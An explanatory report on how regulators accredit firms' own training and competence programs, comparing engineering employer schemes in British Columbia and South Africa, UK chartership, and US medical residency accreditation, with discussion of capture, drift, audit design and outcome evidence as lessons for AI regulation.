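# Lessons for AI from regulators that accredit firms' internal competence programs

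## What it means to accredit a firm's own competence program

Some regulators approve and later audit a firm's own arrangements for training its people, judging their competence and checking their work, rather than testing every worker, product or decision themselves. Together, these arrangements form a competence-assurance program. Accreditation is formal recognition, for a fixed term, that a program meets a published standard. The accreditor may be the regulator itself, an industry body or a private nonprofit. Engineering, medicine, nuclear power, drug manufacturing, medical software and aviation have used or tried versions of this method, and lawmakers drafting rules for AI developers have recently turned to it too.

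When a trainee engineer in the Canadian province of British Columbia works for an accredited employer, most of the assessment for her professional licence is done through her workplace. Her supervisor validates her account of her work. A panel of at least three licensed professionals, drawn from her own firm and other accredited employers, then assesses her experience. The regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, registers her on her employer's recommendation, through what its *Accredited Employer Program* describes as a "low-risk pathway".

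Her case includes every step that recurs in the other schemes. The first is a standard, here the regulator's list of competencies for licensure. The firm writes a program to meet the standard, and the accreditor approves it. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *A Guide to the Accredited Employer Program* describes a staff review of documents, a committee review of the firm's nominees for the panel, and three to four hours of training. The firm then makes a decision about each trainee. An audit should check whether the firm still does what it promised and whether its decisions are right. In British Columbia, the firm's scheduled review comes at renewal, every three years. The last step is a sanction, which for this employer would be the loss of faster assessment. That loss would matter because Ausenco, an engineering company in the scheme, tells recruits that assessment can take as little as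 one to four weeks, compared with 10 to 12 months on the general route.

The accreditor decides whether to approve a firm's program by judging its plan and the people who will carry it out, before the firm has made most of the important decisions.

### Four things a regulator can approve

A regulator can approve at least four kinds of things. It can approve a product, such as a drug or an aircraft design. It can approve a person by giving them a licence. It can approve a firm's management system, which is the way the firm organizes and controls its work. Examples include a training program and a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for controlling work, finding faults and correcting their causes. It can also approve a firm's authority to make, or largely determine, a decision that the regulator would otherwise make, which is called delegation.

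Approving a firm's management system is easy to confuse with delegating decisions to the firm. A regulator that approves a management system learns something about how the firm works but can still make every decision itself, whereas delegation hands some of those decisions to the firm. The six cases differ a good deal in how much the regulator delegates.

| Case | What the overseer approves | Who decides on the person or product | Delegation |
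|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering employers in British Columbia | The firm's training program, then each engineer | The regulator, on the employer's recommendation | Partial |
| Hospitals that train doctors | The training program and the institution that runs it | State boards license doctors; specialty boards examine them | None over the licence |
| Nuclear plants | Training programs, through an industry body | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators | Partial: plants qualify many other staff themselves |
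| Drug makers | Each drug; inspectors also examine the quality system behind it | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug | Limited: firms release batches and make some changes alone |
| FDA precertification of software developers | The developer's management system, in a pilot | The FDA, with a lighter review of each product | Partial, and never a permanent scheme |
| Boeing | A company unit's authority to act for the Federal Aviation Administration | The unit, for many findings; the agency still certifies the design | Full, for the tasks the agency hands over |

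Only Boeing has full delegation, and only for particular tasks. A young doctor, by contrast, takes exams that her hospital does not write, so someone outside the hospital has a chance to notice if her training was poor. We can therefore learn little about accrediting hospitals from a failure at Boeing, or about letting a manufacturer certify its own work from a success in hospitals.

### Why regulators choose this route

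The general method is commonly called management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology standard governs what the firm does, for example by requiring it to install a particular filter. A performance standard governs the firm's output, for example by limiting its emissions. Management-based regulation governs the firm's planning. It requires the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and correct the procedures when they fail, but lets the firm decide much of the content.

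Performance standards work where the regulator can easily measure the result it wants. Technology standards work where firms are similar and their methods change slowly, so that one required method suits them all. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for regulating management, because the firm usually knows better than the government how its actions lead to harm. In food safety, one of their examples, American inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry processors to identify where hazards could arise in their production, set a limit at each point where they could control a hazard, and record what they did when a reading exceeded the limit.

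Professional competence fits the same description fairly well. A regulator cannot easily measure how an engineer will judge an unfamiliar problem ten years from now, and engineering firms do very different work. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues similarly that AI's uses are too varied and changeable for uniform design rules or even uniform performance tests. It makes an exception for narrow applications, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can still be tested like any other brake.

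Another reason is the shortage of government inspectors. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent inspectors twice a year without warning, normally three of them for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the employees knew when to expect the visit. In American securities trading, an industry association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while government inspectors reached 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. These figures measure effort, but not how many faults either group found or what anyone did about them.

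Braithwaite worried that firms may be better able than government to police themselves but unwilling to do it. His remedy, enforced self-regulation, backs the firm's program with legal force. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances, and an agency approves the rules or sends them back. The company sets up an internal compliance group to enforce them. Government inspectors mostly audit that group, and occasionally spot-check the company's operations to see whether the group is catching violations. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of the proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

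Parts of the model existed in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the plans became binding once the government approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. A private accreditor cannot impose such penalties. Its main threat is to withdraw accreditation, and how much that deters a firm depends on what the firm would lose.

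About 90 percent of the dust-control plans that coal mining companies submitted were questionnaires from the agency that the companies had filled in. Braithwaite counted this in the model's favour because it kept approval costs low. But the case for the method is that the rules fit each firm, and a standard form gives up much of that advantage.

How closely a regulator examines a firm's plan before approving it can depend on the regulator's budget. Coglianese and Lazer found that Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the "resource-starved" FDA looked at them only afterwards. Approving a plan also does not ensure that the firm will follow it. Massachusetts required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they would use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. Planning alone can be enough when it reveals savings the firm wants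 anyway, but when a good plan costs money to carry out, the regulator also has to check that the firm does so.

### Capture, drift and audit effectiveness

Three things can go wrong between the accreditor's approval and good work, and each calls for different evidence.

Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees rather than the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in ProMarket, admits that "public interest" is hard to define and suggests using the goals the legislature set for the agency in statute. Showing capture requires a pattern of decisions that depart from those goals in the industry's favour, and reason to think the industry's influence caused it.

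Much of the evidence offered for capture does not meet this standard. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, would become more inclined to the railroads' view as it got older. The letter shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as evidence that capture happened. The movement of people between jobs at an agency and in the industry it regulates also suggests capture without proving it.

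The difficulty is greater in accreditation because closeness to industry is part of the design. The British Columbia panel deliberately includes engineers from the trainee's own firm because they know the work. Better evidence would come from comparing whether panel members pass their own firm's trainees more often than equally good trainees from elsewhere, or whether accreditors with the prospect of an industry job report fewer faults. The wording of the standard also matters. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a vague requirement, such as an "appropriate" procedure, lets a captured inspector interpret it in the firm's favor.

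Drift is the gradual slide of actual practice away from the practice that the accreditor approved, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Scott Snook coined the term "practical drift" while analysing the accidental shooting down of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, which killed 26 peacekeepers. *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, published by ISHN, quotes his definition of it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". To show drift, an observer has to watch the work at more than one date and compare it with the approved program. Records are not enough, because staff can keep filling in a form long after they stop doing what it describes. A single visit cannot distinguish a program that decayed from one that the firm never followed.

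A program can also become outdated while everyone follows it, because the technology has changed. Coglianese and Crum want firms to update their plans continually to prevent what they call "risk management decay". A firm can fix an outdated program by rewriting it, but fixing drift usually means getting people to follow the program again or finding out why they stopped.

Effective audits detect real faults and change what firms do. The number of faults in an audit report does not show how well an audit does either. A report with no findings may come from an excellent firm or a careless auditor. Auditors have some reason to be lenient when the firm chooses and pays them, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that the regulator must then ask whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have caught it.

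One way to measure how well staff detect faults is to plant some. A quality manager at a drug company told Braithwaite about laboratory staff who were used to seeing full-strength results. The manager suspected that they would therefore assume a reading of 80 percent was a mistake and record 100, and began slipping understrength samples into the batch to see whether they noticed.

A back-check is the more general tool. Someone independent repeats a sample of the firm's or the auditor's judgments to see whether they were right. The sample has to be large enough to catch errors. If one in twenty of an employer's recommendations is wrong, a random sample of 20 files will contain no wrong recommendations about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). With 60 files, the chance falls below 5 percent.

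A back-check can miss a poor standard, because the second judge may apply it correctly and reach the same bad answer. Catching that problem requires an outcome test, a measure of results that the firm does not control, such as an independent exam or patient mortality. The Department of Agriculture used tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* alongside its planning rules for meat plants. It did not rely on the tests alone, because inspectors can take only so many samples and some meat has to ship before the laboratory reports. Outcome tests in other fields have the same weakness, often to a greater degree, because crashes and reactor accidents are rare and can be counted only after the harm has happened.

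### When does approval predict good work?

That is the question to answer from the six cases, and simply comparing accredited firms with the rest will not settle it. Accredited firms may do better work because the program improved them, or because they were already better firms and therefore applied. A regulator that only wants to know where to send its inspectors can use accreditation as a guide in either case; Coglianese and Lazer note that firms which decline a voluntary audit are probably the riskier ones. A legislature that wants to make accreditation compulsory needs the first explanation to be true, because once every firm must be accredited, the decision to apply no longer distinguishes better firms from worse ones.

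Some evidence suggests that requiring firms to plan helps. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became mandatory. But American food regulators did not approve those safety plans in advance, so the fall in illness supports requiring plans but doesn't show how much an accreditor's approval would have added.

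## Engineering employers that train and recommend their own engineers

Outside examiners still assess doctors and reactor operators after their employers have trained them, but an engineer in British Columbia's Accredited Employer Program faces less outside scrutiny. Her employer writes the training plan, chooses who enters, confirms her experience and supplies some of the people who judge it. If approving a firm's program in advance can substitute for examining its people, there should be evidence of this in engineering.

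### One trainee's route to a licence

Before a trainee can take part, her employer must send Engineers and Geoscientists BC a training plan. The plan describes how the firm trains, supervises and evaluates its trainees, and how the training covers the competencies that a licence requires. The firm must also fill four roles from its own staff. A Head of Scheme is responsible for the whole program. Supervisors confirm what trainees report about their work. Registration mentors, often people who recently gained their own licence, guide trainees through the assessment system. Panel members, who need at least five years as licensed professionals, judge the finished applications. Joining is free, and a firm with a single trainee can apply.

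The employer then decides which of its trainees to enter. A trainee needs four years of experience, at least two of them with her present employer. The other two may come from a firm whose training the regulator has never reviewed. She assesses her own work against the competencies before it goes to her supervisor and then to the panel. The supervisor should "ideally" hold a licence, so an unlicensed supervisor is allowed.

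The assessment goes quickly partly because the panel reads only applications from accredited employers, so she does not wait in the general queue, and because the employers in effect supply extra assessors. A short wait therefore does not by itself show that anyone read her file carelessly. The "low-risk" label is more telling, because she gets it for where she works, before the panel has read any of her application.

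### The checks that remain

The Professional Practice Exam is the main test of a trainee, apart from her degree, that her employer plays no part in. She must pass it and meet the regulator's law and ethics requirements to get the faster review. The exam covers law, ethics and professional conduct, so it might reveal that a trainee did not understand conflicts of interest, but would not reveal that she had misjudged the soil under a foundation.

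The scheme leaves technical judgment to the supervisor and the panel. The panel members from other employers are the most useful check, but the regulator's guide sets no minimum number of them, so as written, two of the three members could be the trainee's colleagues. The outsiders also have their own interests, because their firms' trainees will come before similar panels and the pool is fairly small. Engineers and Geoscientists BC lists 38 participating organizations, including large consultancies such as Stantec and WSP, four cities and the provincial transport ministry. If an engineer rejects another firm's trainee, that firm's engineers may judge her own trainee the next year. This is a reason to examine the panels' decisions, but it is not evidence that the panels are lenient.

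The three to four hours of program training are enough to explain the forms and the competencies, and experienced engineers may not need much more. But that training is probably not enough to get panel members from 38 organizations to apply the same standard. To do that, the members would have to assess the same files separately and compare their answers. In the guide, Ken Newbert, Head of Scheme at Integral Group, assures other employers that "the effort is minimal" once a firm has its accreditation. Minimal effort could mean either that the program is well designed or that nobody examines it closely.

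The regulator does most of its own checking before it accredits the employer. Neither the guide nor the program's web page describes what the regulator examines at renewal, mentions anyone rereading a sample of past recommendations, or gives pass rates for trainees inside and outside the program.

Pass rates alone would be weak evidence anyway. Suppose 95 percent of the program's trainees succeeded, against 80 percent on the general route. The accredited firms might train people better, but they might also choose to enter only their strongest trainees, or the panels might be more lenient. A back-check could help show whether the panels were lenient or the trainees were strong. The regulator would take a random batch of approved applications, remove the employers' names, and give them to assessors on the general route who did not know the earlier result. If those assessors agreed with the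 panels nearly every time, the "low-risk" label would be justified.

### South Africa's signed promise

South Africa tried relying on employers with even less checking beforehand, though its regulator kept the final decision on registration. The Engineering Council of South Africa (ECSA) is the only body that can register engineers there. A graduate who wants to register usually works under supervision for three to five years as a "candidate", then has to show ECSA that she meets 11 outcomes, which range from analysing engineering problems to acting ethically.

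Some private engineering companies once ran training academies for candidates, but closed them when the economy weakened. ECSA asked employers to sign a Commitment and Undertaking, in which they promised to structure their training around ECSA's competency standards, have registered people supervise their candidates, register their mentors with ECSA, and give candidates regular guidance. ECSA did not formally check the quality of the workplace program. It treated a candidate's eventual registration as evidence that the training had been good.

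The promise therefore had a published standard, but not the approval or audit that usually follow one. ECSA could also do little if an employer broke the promise, because it had no regulatory power over employers. If a firm trained people badly, nobody outside the firm was likely to find out until a candidate applied, three years or more after starting.

Madikane and Moloisane (2021) tried to find out why so many candidates were giving up in *Candidate Retention Strategies*, a study that the council itself published. Of the 18,411 candidate registrations in their figures for 2015 to 2019, 23 percent were cancelled. They asked candidates eight questions in four 90-minute online sessions, each attended by between 89 and 262 people. They also emailed questions to ECSA's registration department and to five other councils, which regulate professions such as architecture and property valuation.

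The candidates complained that fees were too high, ECSA did not answer emails, and mentors were hard to find. Some worked for municipalities that gave them no design work, and others did the same tasks over and over. Several of these problems have little to do with the signed promise. A more relevant complaint was that employers' training still followed ECSA's old registration system, although ECSA had switched to judging candidates by outcomes in 2016. Most mentors had registered under the old rules and could not properly help candidates prepare for the new ones. ECSA ran workshops for mentors from 2016 to 2019, but the candidates were still complaining afterwards.

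The regulator changed the standard, but nothing in the arrangement required the employer to update its program to match. An employer could therefore have kept every promise it made and still have prepared its candidates for the wrong assessment. When Madikane and Moloisane asked whether ECSA would update the Commitment and Undertaking, the registration department answered that it planned to eventually replace the arrangement with certified academies instead of improving it.

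The study is weak evidence on how much the old model was to blame. It did not compare candidates whose employers had signed with those whose employers had not. The sessions were for registered candidates, yet the first question asked why they had cancelled their registration. The summary of their answers doesn't show how many people made each complaint. The council had also approved the academies policy before it published the study, which recommended implementing that policy as soon as possible. Still, the account of the outdated mentors is believable because ECSA spent four years retraining mentors, which it would have had little reason to do if they already knew the rules.

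### Certified academies

ECSA now makes two separate decisions. It certifies the employer as a Training Academy, which means the organization has the management, money and staff to train people. It then accredits each training program the academy runs. The certification and each accreditation last four years. ECSA's *Standard for Certifying Training Academies and Accrediting Engineering Training Programmes* (2022) sets three criteria for a program.

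The program must cover all 11 outcomes. The three that concern solving engineering problems are essential, and no candidate can register without meeting them.

The employer must also have an adequate "work horizon", which ECSA considers by far the most important part of a candidate's development. This means having enough suitable work to last at least four years, with a reasonable variety of tasks that become harder and carry more responsibility over time. The employer has to list its workplace activities and show where each one fits into the training. This requirement addresses the case of the municipal engineer who never designs anything, since mentoring cannot make up for work that the employer does not have. An employer that lacks some of this work can send candidates to another organization for a while.

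The last criterion is qualified mentors, who should be registered professionals in good standing and can come from inside or outside the firm. The academy must measure the performance of its mentors, supervisors and candidates, and must budget for paying mentors.

A visiting team reports what it finds, and an ECSA committee decides what to do. The main rules for programs are these:

| Visit | Finding | ECSA's decision |
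|---|---|---|
| Regular, every four years | No deficiency | Accredit until the next regular visit |
| Regular | A deficiency the firm can fix within two years | Accredit for up to two years, then check by visit or written report |
| Interim | Any deficiency, old or new | Give notice of termination and make a final visit within 12 months |
| Final | Any deficiency | Withdraw accreditation |
| Any | A deficiency, and a clear lack of commitment or capacity to fix it | Give notice of termination and make a final visit within six months |

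These rules are stricter than a signed promise in two useful ways. The team can declare a deficiency if the employer merely fails to show that it meets a criterion, so the employer has to prove its case. The employer must also tell ECSA about changes that could affect compliance, without waiting for the next visit. But ECSA forbids its teams from prescribing how to fix a fault, which follows the logic of management-based regulation.

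The process can still be slow. A team might find a deficiency at a regular visit, find it still unfixed two years later, and make its final visit a year after that. The program would have stayed accredited for about three years after the first finding. That is also the minimum training period, so a graduate could complete an entire program that ECSA knew to be deficient. Candidates asked in 2021 why ECSA did not check their progress during training, and ECSA's registration department told Madikane and Moloisane that academies would submit training reports every year for its assessors to review. If done well, these reviews could matter more than the visit every four years, because assessors would see a candidate's work while there was still time to change it.

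It is too early to judge the academies by their results. Mavuso (2022) reported in *Company endorsed as first certified training academy* that ECSA had endorsed Bosch Ulwazi, a consulting engineering company, as the first academy. The article appeared four days before ECSA approved the revision of its standard that introduced certification, so ECSA presumably judged the company against an earlier version or a draft. In its 2022/23 financial year, ECSA counted four accredited training programs at Bosch Ulwazi.

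ECSA had signed 14 memoranda of understanding with potential academies by March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024/25*. Seven were new that year, against a target of five. The agreements show that employers are interested, but the number of certified academies could be much smaller, because ECSA can meet its target without certifying an academy or training any engineers. ECSA had scheduled a review of the standard for 12 April 2026, so a later revision may now apply.

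### Counting registrations as success

ECSA measures a program's effectiveness by the percentage of candidates who go on to professional registration after completing it. The measure's one real strength is that ECSA carries out the final assessment itself, so an employer cannot raise the percentage just by declaring its own people competent. The same percentage would be much weaker evidence in British Columbia, where the employer's engineers help judge candidates' competence.

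But an academy can raise the percentage without training anyone better, by admitting only graduates who would probably have registered anyway. Losing weak candidates early also helps, because the measure counts only those who complete the program. If an academy takes 20 graduates, eight leave, 12 finish and nine register, its success rate is 75 percent, even though only 45 percent of those who started registered. Mavuso reported that 14 engineers from Bosch Ulwazi's program had registered, but the article does not give the number who began.

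Like the employer, ECSA wants the figure to rise. Its stated objective for the academies is to speed up the candidate phase and register more people. In the council's annual report, Madikane, one of the two researchers from 2021 and by then ECSA's president, called it critical to increase the rate at which candidates become professionals. ECSA also gets most of its income from annual fees paid by the people it registers. The firm, the candidate and the assessor would therefore all welcome a higher figure, and nobody involved has an obvious reason to check whether it rose because the standard fell.

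There is no sign that ECSA has lowered its standard. The 2021 candidates complained that registration was slow and hard to understand, which would be surprising if ECSA were approving people too easily. The recent totals can't settle whether the standard has changed. ECSA registered 1,215 new professionals in 2024/25, up from 869 the year before, but so few academies are operating that they can hardly account for the increase. ECSA partly credits its meetings with employers about which engineering work it will reserve for registered people. It also registered 3,600 new candidates in 2024/25, but comparing that number with the new professionals would not give a success rate, because most of those professionals started as candidates years earlier.

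A better measure would be the share of all academy entrants who pass ECSA's assessment at the first attempt. ECSA could compare them with candidates who had similar degrees but trained elsewhere. The comparison would be more convincing if assessors did not know where each candidate had trained. Even this would measure only readiness to register, not whether the engineers later did sound work.

Britain also separates approving the training from judging the engineer. The Engineering Council's *Qualifications and apprenticeships* describes a common standard under which licensed engineering institutions recognise training and professional development programs. One of these institutions, the Institution of Engineering and Technology, accredits employers' development schemes. These schemes prepare engineers for the institution's own professional review, which includes an interview. Engineers who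 complete a scheme must still go through that review before they can become chartered.

This arrangement costs more than British Columbia's because the institution must find and train reviewers for every applicant. But if one employer's trainees keep failing, the institution has evidence that the employer's scheme is poor, and that evidence comes from reviewers the employer did not nominate. In British Columbia, a lenient panel could pass trainees from a weak scheme, leaving both problems undetected.

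### Engineers whom the developer pays

Who checks an engineer still matters after she gets her licence. British Columbia has long used "professional reliance" to manage its forests, minerals and water. A company that wants to log, mine or build hires a qualified professional, such as an engineer, biologist or forester. The government then relies on that person's judgment, sometimes for decisions that its own officials would otherwise make. The professional has a duty to the public, but the company chooses and pays her.

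In 2018 the lawyer Mark Haddock reviewed this approach for the provincial government. His 121 recommendations included creating an office to oversee the bodies that regulate the professions. Later that year the legislature passed the Professional Governance Act, which created a superintendent to do this. The act also allowed those bodies to regulate firms as well as individuals.

Since 2021, engineering firms in the province have needed a permit to practise from Engineers and Geoscientists BC. Each firm must write a plan for ethics, quality management and continuing education, and name licensed professionals responsible for it. The regulator can audit the firm against the plan. The permit system is also a competence-assurance program, and its sanction is much stronger than the Accredited Employer Program's, because a firm that loses its permit can no longer practise engineering, while an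 employer that loses its accreditation has to send its trainees through the slower route.

The firm audits could also make the training scheme more reliable with little extra work. An auditor already visiting an accredited employer could pick a few recently licensed engineers, review the work behind the experience they claimed, and ask whether an outsider would have recommended them. An audit that checked only the written plan would miss poorly trained engineers, as well as competent ones who gave clients the answers those clients wanted.

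## Hospitals accredited to train doctors

American teaching hospitals, like British Columbia's accredited engineering firms, employ the people they train and judge whether those people have become competent. But new doctors must also pass exams that their employers don't write or mark. This makes it easier in medicine than in engineering to compare an employer's opinion of its own training with how the graduates perform.

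After medical school, a doctor spends three to seven years in a residency, treating patients under supervision that loosens as she improves. Many doctors then do a fellowship, which is another one to three years of training in a subspecialty. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), a private nonprofit founded in 1981, accredits both kinds of program. In the 2025–26 academic year, ACGME counted 14,237 accredited programs at 908 institutions. These programs had 172,746 residents and fellows, about one in seven American physicians.

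### A voluntary standard that hospitals can hardly refuse

ACGME describes its standards as voluntary, but a hospital that rejected them would stand to lose substantial Medicare funding. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, helps hospitals pay for residents' training, but only in approved programs, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). For doctors, approval almost always means ACGME accreditation. The American Society of Hematology's *CY 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule Summary* reports that Medicare officials read the law as also covering programs that lead to specialty certification, a possible alternative to accreditation. But the boards that certify specialists generally expect accredited training too.

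A doctor has even less choice than her hospital. *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's majority staff, notes that she cannot get a state licence without residency training. So nearly every residency is accredited, and researchers have no natural comparison group of unaccredited American programs.

The profession largely runs the accreditor, ACGME. National associations of doctors, hospitals, medical schools and specialty boards nominate most of its directors. The board also includes residents and members of the public, and its chair in 2023–24 was not a doctor. The directors leave most accreditation decisions to 28 specialty review committees, each made up mainly of volunteer doctors, with a resident or fellow and a public member.

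### Who judges the resident and who judges the program

The hospital judges whether a resident is competent. Senior doctors watch her work, and a faculty committee rates her twice a year on a competence scale that the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) calls the Milestones. At the end of her training, the program director decides whether she is ready to practise on her own. ACGME judges the program without examining the resident herself. It checks whether the program has enough suitable patients, teachers, supervision and time for learning, and it separately accredits the institution that runs the program.

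Each autumn the review committees look at data on every program, which Caniano and colleagues (2021) list in *Reasons for Data-Prompted Site Visits*. The data include changes of leadership, the number of residents and faculty who left, and how much research the residents and faculty did. The committees also read confidential surveys of both groups, and case logs, in which residents record the procedures they have done. A surgical program can get into trouble if its graduates did too few operations of a required type.

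Hospitals send Milestones ratings to ACGME, but ACGME has said it does not use them to decide accreditation. This is sensible, because a hospital that expected low ratings to endanger its program would have a reason to inflate them.

The data do include one outcome test, the share of graduates who pass their specialty board's exam on the first attempt. ACGME's threshold is fairly lenient, because a program falls short only if its three-year pass rate is both below 80 percent and among the lowest 5 percent in the specialty. A hospital can also improve its rate by recruiting medical students who are good at exams. Still, the pass rate is a much stronger outside check than British Columbia's exam on law and ethics.

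If the data look bad, the committee can ask for a written progress report or send visitors. It then chooses among continued accreditation, continued accreditation with a warning, probation and withdrawal.

### The 312 programs that got a visit

Between January 2015 and March 2020, the committees ordered visits to 312 programs because of their annual data. That was under 3 percent of the more than 12,000 accredited programs. Caniano and colleagues read the committees' letters to those programs, the visitors' reports and the decisions that followed. ACGME, where Caniano worked, funded the study.

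The residents' survey was the most common reason for a visit. Of the 214 programs that had a single visit, the committees cited the survey for 180 and gave no other reason for 110. They cited low exam pass rates less often, for 28 percent of hospital-based programs, 16 percent of medical programs and 13 percent of surgical ones. The system therefore depends more on what residents choose to report than on exam results.

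The visitors confirmed the committee's concerns in 67 to 77 percent of programs that had a single visit, depending on the type of specialty. In 34 percent of these programs, they also found possible violations that the committee had not raised. The annual data had missed these problems even in programs already under suspicion, so the data may also miss problems in programs that look healthy.

A visit was much more likely to end badly for a surgical program. These were the decisions for programs that had one visit and had been in good standing beforehand:

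| Type of program | In good standing before the visit | Kept that status | Received a warning | Probation or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-based | 40 | 31 | 8 | 1 |
| Medical | 78 | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| Surgical | 65 | 33 | 28 | 4 |

The other 98 programs needed two or three visits. At the first visit, visitors found that 92 percent of them were still struggling with long-standing problems. By March 2020, 70 percent had returned to continued accreditation, compared with 78 percent of the programs that had one visit. The committees had withdrawn accreditation from only six of the 312 programs.

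About three-quarters of programs responded to the pressure by making changes before the visitors arrived, such as adding review sessions for the board exam. Fourteen of the 214 programs with a single visit replaced their director after the warning letter. Among the 98 with repeat visits, the study counted 56 changes of director, or 57 percent, but it added up the changes before each visit, so it may have counted some programs twice.

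It is harder to show that the training improved. The committees picked many of these programs because of a bad survey, and a program that scores unusually badly one year will tend to score better the next, even if nobody does anything. The study had no comparison group of similar programs that the committees left alone or asked only for a written report. Programs may also have aimed some of the changes at the survey itself, since their most urgent need was to raise their scores.

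Teaching institutions have their own education committees, which resemble the compliance groups in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation and can carry out a special review of a weak program. Yet among the 98 programs with the most stubborn problems, the visitors reported a special review before the first visit in only three. They reported that there had been none in 40 and did not mention the matter in the other 55. Even if some reviews went unrecorded, institutions often seem to have waited for the accreditor to act, which is discouraging for any scheme that relies on a firm's internal auditors.

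ACGME also used to visit every program once a decade. It paused those visits during the pandemic and then abolished them. Since January 2024 it has visited a random 1 to 2 percent of programs each year, according to its annual report for 2023–24. A resident in a five-year program has at most about a 10 percent chance of seeing one of these visits, so the visits will not deter many hospitals. They are mainly useful for checking the data. If visitors often find serious faults in randomly chosen programs with good surveys, ACGME will know that the surveys are missing things. It should publish how often that happens.

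### Why a resident might keep quiet

Residents have the best view of their training program, but they also have a reason not to report its problems to ACGME. If ACGME withdraws accreditation, the hospital loses money and prestige. A resident may have to find another hospital partway through her training, or finish with a qualification that licensing and specialty boards question, and she could lose her career.

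The closure of Hahnemann University Hospital in Philadelphia shows how disruptive losing a program can be for residents. In June 2019 the hospital's owner announced that it would close because it was losing money, and more than 550 residents and fellows had to look for new places within weeks. Most found them, but some had to move to other cities. The owner tried to sell the hospital's federally funded training positions in bankruptcy court, and a group of local health systems bid $55 million, but Medicare officials objected and the sale fell through. ACGME had not caused any of this. The closure gave residents elsewhere an example of what losing a program involves, but there is no evidence that it changed how they answered their surveys.

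The evidence of pressure over working hours is more direct. ACGME has limited residents to 80 hours a week since 2003. In an anonymous survey at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, which the House Judiciary Committee cites, 43.8 percent of residents said they had experienced or witnessed pressure to exceed the limits or underreport their hours. The survey covers only one institution, and the figure combines residents who felt the pressure themselves with those who saw it. Jason Melehani, a former Stanford resident, told the committee that colleagues in surgical specialties expected to be criticized as inefficient if they honestly reported working more than 80 hours. Melehani had been in a dispute with Stanford over outside pay, but the incentive he described is plausible, because an understaffed department would rather blame a resident for being slow than record a violation.

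Some residents do report problems, since their survey triggered most of the visits. The visitors' reports suggest that when residents complain, they are usually right. But nobody can tell from those reports how many residents at other programs had the same complaints and gave reassuring answers. To find out, ACGME could compare the hours residents report in the survey with hospital computer records, which show when each doctor was entering orders and notes.

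The fear of losing accreditation is also larger than the record justifies. In Caniano and colleagues' sample, a director was far more likely to lose her job after a bad survey than residents were to lose their program. ACGME could tell residents this. Medicare could also help by guaranteeing that the money for a resident's training follows her if her program closes. It took a small step in this direction in 2026. A hospital can get extra Medicare funding for a new residency program, but generally only if at least 90 percent of the program's residents have not trained in that specialty before. Hall Render's *CMS Changes to Graduate Medical Education in 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) explains that residents from closed programs no longer count in this calculation, so a new program can accept them without risking its funding.

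### Do accredited programs produce better doctors?

The most informative study, *Evaluating Obstetrical Residency Programs Using Patient Outcomes* (Asch and colleagues, 2009), examined about 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who delivered the babies had completed their training at 107 residency programs. The researchers adjusted for differences among the patients and ranked the programs by how often the mothers had major complications.

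Patients of doctors from the worst fifth of programs had complications in 13.6 percent of births, compared with 10.3 percent for the best fifth, a difference of about one in every 30 births. The rankings were similar across nine measures of complications, some of them overlapping, which suggests that the programs really did differ, although ranking programs by their results will always produce some gap by chance. The rankings also barely changed when the researchers adjusted for doctors' licensing exam scores, so the better programs had not simply recruited better exam-takers.

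This is good evidence that where a doctor trains matters, although better programs might also attract students with strengths that exams miss. The study did not compare accredited programs with unaccredited ones, so we can learn little from it about whether accreditation helps. It does show that programs with the same accreditation can produce doctors whose patients fare quite differently. ACGME's annual data do not include the results of graduates' patients, which would be a much better outcome test than an exam. Such a test would be slow, since a program might have changed a great deal by the time its graduates had treated enough patients to judge it.

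Two large randomized trials tested ACGME's shift rules for residents. From 2011, ACGME limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts and allowed more senior residents longer shifts, with minimum rest periods. Many surgeons complained that the rules forced residents to leave in the middle of a patient's care. For the trials, ACGME agreed to waive the shift rules for randomly chosen programs but kept the 80-hour limit on the work week.

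The FIRST trial assigned 117 general surgery programs to standard or flexible duty-hour rules for the 2014–15 academic year. Bilimoria and colleagues reported the results in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016). Among 138,691 patients, 9.1 percent died or had a serious complication within 30 days under flexible rules, compared with 9.0 percent under standard rules. Of the residents on flexible rules, 7.0 percent said they had left during an operation, compared with 13.2 percent of those on standard rules. Residents on flexible rules were not significantly more dissatisfied with their overall well-being, but they more often said their hours cut into their personal lives.

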